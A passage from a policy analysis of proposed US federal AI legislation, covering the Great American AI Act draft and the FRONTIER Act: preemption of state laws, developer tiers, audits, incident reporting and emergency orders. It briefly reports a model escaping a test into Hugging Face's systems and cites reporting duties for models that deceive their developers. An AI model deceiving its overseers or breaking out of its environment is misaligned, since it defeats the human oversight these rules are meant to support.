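The harder cases are laws that demand a result without specifying how to achieve it. The table compares the Idaho law with two invented ones:

| Rule | Out of Control's reading | Bullock's test |
|---|---|---|
| Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts (Idaho) | Survives | Should survive, because a product feature is enough |
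| Nobody may offer minors a chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm | Probably survives as a rule on offering a product | Falls if only training can achieve this |
| Developers must remove pro-suicide material from training data | Falls | Falls |

The rule on capable chatbots is realistic, since California considered a similar bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted chatbots that pose certain risks to children. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than 130 organizations, quotes critics who argued that AB 1064 would force companies to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". A company could make the same argument in court under Section 121. The newsletter concedes that it is "not obvious" what would happen to a law on AI systems that companies could obey only by changing a model.

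Congress could settle most of this by adding a sentence to Section 121 providing that a law on offering or using an AI product remains valid even if the easiest way to comply is to change how the developer trains the model. Without it, a company would have an incentive to claim that it could comply only by retraining the model.

### Does all safety work happen during training?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, goes further than Bullock in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*. It argues that the distinction between development and deployment fails because "all core safety work" happens during development. A company that only deploys a model has no access to its training data or weights, so it cannot remove a bias or a dangerous ability. Demand Progress similarly argues that the only way to stop a model from helping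 to build a biological weapon is to train it not to.

The draft would block fewer laws than these groups fear, because training, though often the best place to fix a problem, is rarely the only one. Since 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, as one of its main defences against help with biological weapons. Companies can also restrict who can use a model, and a bank can stop using a lending model that treats applicants unfairly.

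Some of the laws on Demand Progress's list look fairly safe from being blocked. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky, for example, allow a self-driving car to operate only if its system can obey traffic laws and bring the car to a safe stop. These are rules about using a car on a road, and Section 121 protects rules on use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the better point that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, so their training records may be the only way to find out what went wrong. A person suing under a general law could still demand whatever records exist, but a state could not pass a training-specific rule requiring AI developers to keep them.

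### Lawsuits and laws not yet written

Demand Progress also argues in its letter that the threat of litigation over preemption would do more damage than any court ruling, because a state attorney general with a limited budget may decide not to enforce a law against a company that can afford years in court.

This worry is more serious because the block lasts only three years. Suppose a company challenges a chatbot law at the start of that period, and a judge suspends the law while the case proceeds. If the state wins two years later, it will already have gone without the law for most of the time the block could have stopped it. A company could therefore benefit from a weak argument as long as it persuaded one judge early on.

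Bullock is more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The first frontier laws were meant as a starting point, and states may want much stronger rules as AI becomes more capable. The draft would block two of California's November 2026 recommendations, setting safety standards that a model must meet before release and sending independent testers to check models during training, because both would regulate development. The state's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency might survive, since it would apply to models already in use.

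### When the block and the duties expire

Trahan's office explains the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to stay involved as court decisions and technology develop. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, its main provisions would run as follows:

| Provision | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Block on state laws | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
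| Incident reports to CAISI | By about 30 June 2027, when the reporting system is due | 1 January 2030 |
| Frameworks and audits | By 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 | No expiry |

The block, the transparency duties and the audits each have a separate expiry clause, so a later Congress could renew the block and let the duties lapse, or do the reverse. Temporary bans on state action also tend to last. In 1998, Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, which it extended repeatedly and made permanent in 2016.

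If Congress let the block expire, states could presumably enforce their old laws again. New laws might take longer. Section 121 forbids states to "establish" a law on model development, so a legislature might not be able to pass one in 2029 that takes effect when the block ends. The delay could be especially long in Texas, where the legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. If the block ended in January 2030, the next regular session would open a year later. The sponsors could avoid this by letting states pass laws during the block that take effect after it ends.

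### If a court strikes down half the bargain

The draft also does not specify what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. It has neither a severability clause, which many laws include to keep the remaining parts in force, nor an inseverability clause, which would invalidate certain parts if another were struck down. Without either clause, courts usually presume that Congress would want the rest of the law to survive.

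The publication duties are the ones courts are most likely to strike down. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and frameworks and transparency reports require companies to publish their views on a contested subject. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. An AI company could argue that requiring it to assess catastrophic risk is much the same.

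The government would have a decent reply, because courts give it more freedom to require factual disclosures about a company's products, such as a model's release date or test score. Confidential incident reports are also easier to defend than published opinions about risk. A court might therefore strike down only some of the duties, but those struck down could include the frameworks that auditors are supposed to check.

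If that happened, Section 121 would probably still prevent states from enforcing or replacing SB 53, even though the federal duties that justified the block would be gone. A company that disliked both the state and federal rules would have a good reason to bring the case.

A court could also strike down the block on state laws but keep the federal duties, leaving companies subject to both federal and state rules, though this is less likely. In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress cannot order states not to legislate. States could argue that Section 121 gives them such an order for the many models that no federal rule covers. Congress would reply that the section gives developers a right to build models free of state rules, much as a 1978 law frees airlines from state control of their fares. A court would probably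 accept this argument.

The simplest remedy is a one-way clause that ends the block on state laws if a court strikes down the requirements for frameworks, transparency reports or audits. Companies would then have much less to gain from suing. A two-way clause would be riskier, because a state that defeated the block in court would also end the federal duties.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

In 2025, Republicans tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed cutting it to five years, but the AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American union federation, told senators that the new version was "dangerously worse" than the original. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

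Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats in Congress, opposed the idea and noted that 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year. The bill's final text came out in December without preemption.

Demand Progress is wrong to claim that the block in the June draft is no narrower than these earlier attempts, only harder to see. The ten-year moratorium covered nearly all laws aimed at AI, including those on its use, so it would have blocked a state law that makes employers tell job applicants when AI is ranking them. Section 121 would not block that law. The draft's block is also seven years shorter and, unlike the moratorium, comes with federal duties on frontier developers. Still, a 99-to-1 vote makes many members wary of anything that resembles the moratorium.

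### Objections from Democrats, unions and campaigners

The leaders of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft on the day it came out. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), co-chairs Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it as it stood. Lieu later promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News.

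Bullock responds by asking which existing bill does meet the moment, since most federal AI bills have been far less ambitious. This is a fair challenge to the commission, but it does not answer those who would prefer no federal law to one that blocks state laws. Bullock also opposes passing the draft as written and considers it worse than nothing on balance, mainly because it would block state laws.

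In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union objected more bluntly. They answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. They also wrote that it gives "free rein" to a few billionaires, which leaves out the audits and the penalties of $1 million a day. But their members have little to gain from the frontier duties, which don't address AI that sets wages or decides whom to hire. A worker who cares mainly about those issues could reasonably see the exchange as a loss with no benefit.

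The ACLU warned that the draft would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers, including through privacy, antidiscrimination and safety rules. General laws on privacy and discrimination would remain in force, so the warning applies mainly to laws written specifically for AI.

State lawmakers from both parties objected. More than 200 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The signers expected technology companies to use the block against laws its sponsors never meant it to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organized petitions against the block in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, says it would normally welcome a modest federal law as a minimum standard, but argues that the block would stop states from doing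 more.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another campaign group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft could probably meet that test for catastrophic risk if the sponsors fixed its main defects, but it cannot for child safety or employment, because it offers almost nothing to replace the state laws it might block in those areas.

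Bullock therefore proposes one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace only the state frontier laws. Bullock expects most people working on AI safety, and some child-safety advocates, would then support the draft or at least stop opposing it. If the newsletter is right that the draft already blocks little more than those laws, the sponsors would lose little by writing that limit into the text.

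### The case for the block, and doubts on the right

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argue that AI's risks cross state lines. They also want a framework that can outlast changes of Congress and administration, which they think requires support from both parties. The first point is a strong argument for federal rules on frontier models, since a model trained in California can cause harm in any state. But it does not justify also blocking state laws on models that would have no federal rules.

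Industry groups liked the idea of national rules but were less enthusiastic about the details. TechNet, which represents technology executives, hoped the draft would advance a "long-overdue conversation" and help avoid a patchwork of conflicting state laws. So far, state rules for frontier developers differ little because New York copied most of SB 53, although reporting deadlines vary. NetChoice, another industry group, supported the effort overall but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", which it feared could expose trade secrets. The Center for Data Innovation considered the draft among the most serious federal attempts so far but thought its details needed work (Maldonado, 2026, *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, claimed that large technology companies were celebrating the draft, but these industry statements are much more guarded.

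Some Republicans also object to the block. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Others dislike the duties on developers, and the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that House Republicans worry about inhibiting innovation. Narrowing the block might win over some Democrats and conservatives such as Roy, but it would give Republicans who want preemption less reason to accept the audits.

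The sponsors have limited power to advance the draft. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of this legislation, but neither holds a leadership post there. Bullock adds that neither seems to have party leaders' backing.

The White House has wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Axios reported when the draft came out that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The draft's block on state laws would therefore appeal to it more than the duties on developers. Eight days later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from public use, a stricter measure than anything the draft would allow.

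## How did the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 change the duties?

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-developer duties as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, backed by the same six House members as the draft. The bill changes nearly every duty and adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to order a developer to suspend a dangerous model.

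The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill omits the draft's provisions on fraud and data-centre energy use, which DLA Piper had listed among those taken from other bipartisan bills. It also omits whistleblower protection. It keeps the block on state laws in a narrower form, but neither the block nor the duties would expire.

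In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text. Several changes fix problems that critics had found in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had opposed the draft's block on state laws but viewed the bill more favorably, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

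Under the draft, CAISI would have run the system. The bill does not mention CAISI and gives the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, licensed auditors and which model changes require a new report. That is a lot for a new office, and the bill authorizes no money for it. The only fees the bill provides for would cover the cost of registering developers. CAISI's staff could presumably help, but the sponsors should restore the draft's $100 million a year or let the Under Secretary charge fees for the rest of the work.

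### Three sizes of developer

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives replaces the draft's two tiers with three. Developers in each higher tier must also meet all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
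| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A framework, a yearly compliance audit, summaries of risks from internal use, and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Assessments by a licensed IVO, at least every six months |

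Removing the revenue floor closes the draft's loophole for well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Tamarack, the invented company with $2 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue last year, would have had no duties under the draft. Under the bill, it is at least a frontier developer. If it also had revenue of $15 million the year before and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development, it is a large frontier developer and needs a framework and an auditor.

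The bill also requires a company's size to be assessed on the first day of each month. A company whose sales rose sharply in January would move up a tier within weeks, while under the draft it would not have moved up until the next calendar year.

But a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up, which leaves gaps at each end. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model. So does an established company that earns $600 million a year but trains its models cheaply. Running 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, enough for about 10^26 operations, would cost roughly $66 million at $2 per chip-hour:

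15,000 chips × 2,190 hours × $2 ≈ $66 million

A frugal company could train several frontier models while spending well under $1 billion. The discussion draft would have required it to publish a framework and hire a licensed auditor, but the FRONTIER Act would require neither. A lower spending threshold would cover this company. Dropping the revenue test would cover developers that spend enough to qualify but have too little revenue.

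The top tier changed more. Revenue of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, over three times the level at which the draft required a licensed auditor. The $10 billion spending test will exclude more companies. Franklin said the bill would cover only a "handful of companies" and tie coverage to their investment in AI. That describes the top tier well, but a start-up that trains one model above 10^26 operations would still have to provide transparency and incident reports.

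The start-up would also face the same maximum penalty as Google, $1 million per violation per day, and the bill still doesn't list factors for a judge to consider. Because the sponsors removed the revenue floor, they should set a lower maximum for the lowest tier.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. This restriction is a mistake, especially for the computing threshold. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

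The affiliate definition still contains the drafting mistake, so the spending and revenue of a parent that directly owns a laboratory might not count.

### A revised definition of catastrophe

The bill fixes most of the wording problems in the draft's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers harm to which a model "materially" contributes, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, so one developer's careless release should no longer excuse another developer whose model provides the same information.

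The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build. This would probably cover help building the tools that a skilled team of hackers would use, though the discussion draft's definition left out attacks by such teams.

The bill makes one change for the worse. It restores the state laws' requirement that the deaths or losses arise from a single incident, so the damage from many smaller attacks would no longer be counted together.

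### Incidents, internal use and registration

The draft would have given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The bill allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This follows New York's law and makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation.

The FRONTIER Act also improves the list of incidents that developers must report. It drops the draft's overbroad item on failed safeguards and adds actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would still have to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

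Whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion is less clear under this list than under the draft's. A failure of isolation controls is no longer enough to trigger the duty, and the deception item has the same exception for tests as SB 53. The duty would therefore probably depend on "loss of control", which the bill still does not define. If the phrase covers models that break out of a test and into another company's systems, as it should, OpenAI's report would have been due on 21 or 22 July, three days after it found evidence in its logs. The draft would have given OpenAI until early August.

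When the sponsors introduced the bill, Houchin cited the escape and said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But it could stay private under the bill, because incident reports would remain confidential and a developer still wouldn't have to warn the organizations its model had broken into.

The 24-hour rule for threats to life is unchanged, and still doesn't name the law enforcement agency that should get the report.

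Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The draft had made this voluntary. The summaries would be due every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

Registration is new, and the sponsors took most of it from New York's law. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its owners, offices and contact people. It would have to renew the statement every year. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Companies in the lowest tier would not have to register, so the government would have no list of the small laboratories that have crossed 10^26 operations.

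### Frameworks and transparency reports

The most useful change to frameworks is that the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for them within 180 days and review those requirements every year. The draft let the Secretary of Commerce choose whether to set any. If the department met the deadline, companies would know what a framework had to contain about six months before the first ones were due.

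The FRONTIER Act still doesn't require a framework to explain how the company applies mitigations, and it drops the draft's item on managing risks from internal use. A framework would have to describe how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but not how it controls the model afterwards. The Under Secretary could probably add both requirements by rule.

Developers that redact a transparency report or framework would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. This matters most for small developers, whose redacted material nobody outside the company would otherwise see. But the grounds for redaction now also include protecting a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could use that phrase to hide most of what readers want to know about its safeguards.

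A developer could also delay publishing a transparency report if it released a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, such as to an intelligence agency. The Under Secretary still had to receive the report by the time of release.

The bill extends the transparency rules to more companies, but reports from the lowest tier could still contain almost nothing about risk, because they only have to cover assessments carried out under a framework.

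### Two kinds of audit

The bill splits the draft's single audit in two, separating checks on compliance from judgments about adequacy.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. As in Illinois, neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

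This audit is narrower than the compliance check in the draft. It covers only the framework, so the auditor would not have to look for unreported incidents. The sponsors should restore that requirement.

Only very large developers would need an IVO to assess whether their safety practices are adequate. The IVO could give parts of the work to specialist organizations, which should help with the shortage of people who understand both pathogens and frontier models. The specialists would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

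The deadline for hiring an IVO is one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. This avoids penalizing companies when no IVO is available, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed six months later, the largest developers would have until the middle of 2029 to hire an IVO. An administration that opposed the requirement could delay the first licence much longer. A yearly report on the IVO market from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would at least make the delay visible.

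Once the IVO delivers an assessment, the bill sets a strict timetable. For a report delivered on 1 March, it would run as follows:

| Day | Latest date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, to carry out the recommendations |
| 21 | 22 March | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate |
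| 30 | 31 March | The developer files its own report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment with a summary |

The IVO has seven days from receiving the developer's answer, so a quick answer brings the opinion forward.

If the IVO finds a new problem between regular assessments, it must report it within seven days. The developer then has seven days to answer, the IVO has another seven to give its opinion, and the Under Secretary must receive both within 21 days after the developer gets the report. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish these extra reports. If an IVO discovered in April that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the public might not learn of it until the next regular assessment, as late as September.

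The bill would also give IVOs some protection when they report problems. An IVO would not lose its licence over an unsafe model if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. But the protection doesn't apply if the IVO's own work was deficient, so an IVO that discovered its own mistake would still risk its licence by admitting it.

### Could a developer still ignore its auditor?

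The bill only partly addresses Bullock's objection that developers could ignore an auditor's findings. It drops the draft's words "if any" and requires the developer to report what it has done or will do to carry out the recommendations. But it doesn't require the developer to carry them out, so a company could reject every recommendation and pay no penalty as long as it filed its paperwork on time.

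The company would have to act more publicly than before. Customers and investors could read the redacted assessment and see, for example, that an IVO had recommended stronger filters against help with biological weapons. They would not necessarily see how the company responded, because it doesn't have to publish its response or the IVO's opinion of that response. Requiring the company to publish that opinion would make public pressure much more effective. State attorneys general and federal officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered excessive, but the bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees.

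If an IVO decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must now refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order to force a fix. Under the draft, a company that obeyed the audit rules could have avoided a referral.

The remaining gap concerns models that fail the IVO's test but do not pose an imminent risk. A binding deadline for corrective action would close it.

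### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers frontier developers of every size.

That trigger is much looser than it sounds. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent creates such a risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. Read literally, the definition could cover every model that poses a catastrophic risk. A court might give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning, but courts usually follow a statute's own definitions. The sponsors should specify how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

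An order could shut a model down completely, bar certain users or uses, or let the model stay available on condition that the developer adds particular safeguards. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by retraining and renaming the model.

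Orders would have little effect on weights that a developer had already published. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not unconnected people who have downloaded a copy.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided in writing that there was no time. The slowest possible schedule looks like this:

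| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for a decision after a hearing requested on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

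A developer could speed this up by asking for a hearing immediately. The Secretary would then have to decide by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week later at the latest. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints also runs the hearing.

A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if the risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

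The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, the developer might never get to challenge the evidence in court. A 45-day suspension would cost a company about $3.7 billion in revenue if the model earned $30 billion a year. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which prevents the worst abuse, but a court hearing on the evidence within the first two weeks would be a fairer safeguard.

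The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so people using a model might lose access to it without an official explanation. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could also face up to ten years in prison.

### The Fable 5 order

The export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market came on 12 June 2026, six weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but companies that sell software online usually don't know their customers' nationality, which helps explain why everyone lost access.

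The sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act does not mention that order. Both the Act and the order let the Commerce Department, which also runs most export controls, take a frontier model off the market.

The bill would allow much the same restriction, since an emergency order could apply to particular categories of people. The main differences are procedural. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to identify the risk, describe any corrective action that would remove it, tell Congress within three days, and end or renew the order on a fixed schedule. Export-control law imposes no comparable timetable, and the 2018 statute behind it exempts decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. A company that considers an export-control order baseless has few ways to contest it.

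Soon after the order, LawAI, the research institute where Bullock works, argued that the incident showed the need to address national security risks from advanced AI in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". Emergency orders would be a clear improvement by that standard, even though the review of provisional orders is weak.

Under the bill, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through Section 8. A developer could go straight to court to challenge any order that broke this rule.

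It is unclear whether the rule would have stopped the Fable 5 order. It applies when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. An administration could present an export-control order as a way to keep valuable technology from foreign rivals. A judge would then decide whether that was the real reason. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating directly whether export controls may apply to public access to a model.

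One drawback of the rule is that no other department could step in on the same ground if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act on a dangerous model. The rule might also prevent the Under Secretary from writing a regulation that forces developers to follow an IVO's recommendations. If "imminent" covers any present risk, requiring a company to fix a model before releasing it could count as restricting the release outside Section 8. The sponsors should exempt corrective action after an audit.

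### A narrower block on state laws

The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of any AI model. The bill blocks states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosures about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and assessments related to catastrophic risk
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

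This is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock proposed. The main requirements of California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws fall within the three areas. California's training-data and watermarking laws and Colorado's law on automated decisions mostly fall outside them. The bill also expressly preserves general laws, state purchasing rules, and laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI systems.

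States would keep some power even over frontier models. The bill would probably block California's November 2026 recommendations for independent testing and wider incident reporting. It would probably allow state safety standards and emergency shutdowns because they are not disclosures, audits or incident reports, though a developer could argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal one. SB 53's employee protections should survive for the same reason, which matters because the bill has none of its own.

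The third area is broader than the others because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic risk or to frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require the makers of a small medical model to report misdiagnoses. Adding the word "catastrophic" would solve this problem.

The word "new" could also cause an avoidable lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because it has been in force since January 2026. A court would probably reject that argument, because the sponsors want a single national standard and the bill forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them.

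A more serious problem is that the block would begin at enactment, but the federal incident-reporting system would not be due for 180 days, and frameworks and compliance audits for a year. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its existing framework rules for up to a year before any federal rule replaced them. Each part of the block should start only when the matching federal duty does. This matters more now that the block is permanent, because Congress could no longer let it expire if it was unhappy with the results.

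### Where federal policy stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the science committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. In early September, LegiScan still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

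CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. By the end of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

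In November, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, as News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026) noted. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act must pass by 3 January 2027 or be reintroduced. Subramanyam had called for a bill that could "actually pass this Congress", but the Act now looks very unlikely to do so. A new version would need President Trump's signature and the support of Democratic leaders, who may prefer the framework that Lieu's commission promised.

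In the meantime, the federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, according to a November note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

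If the companies meet that date, they will have auditors at least a year before the FRONTIER Act could have required it. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not face the bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.
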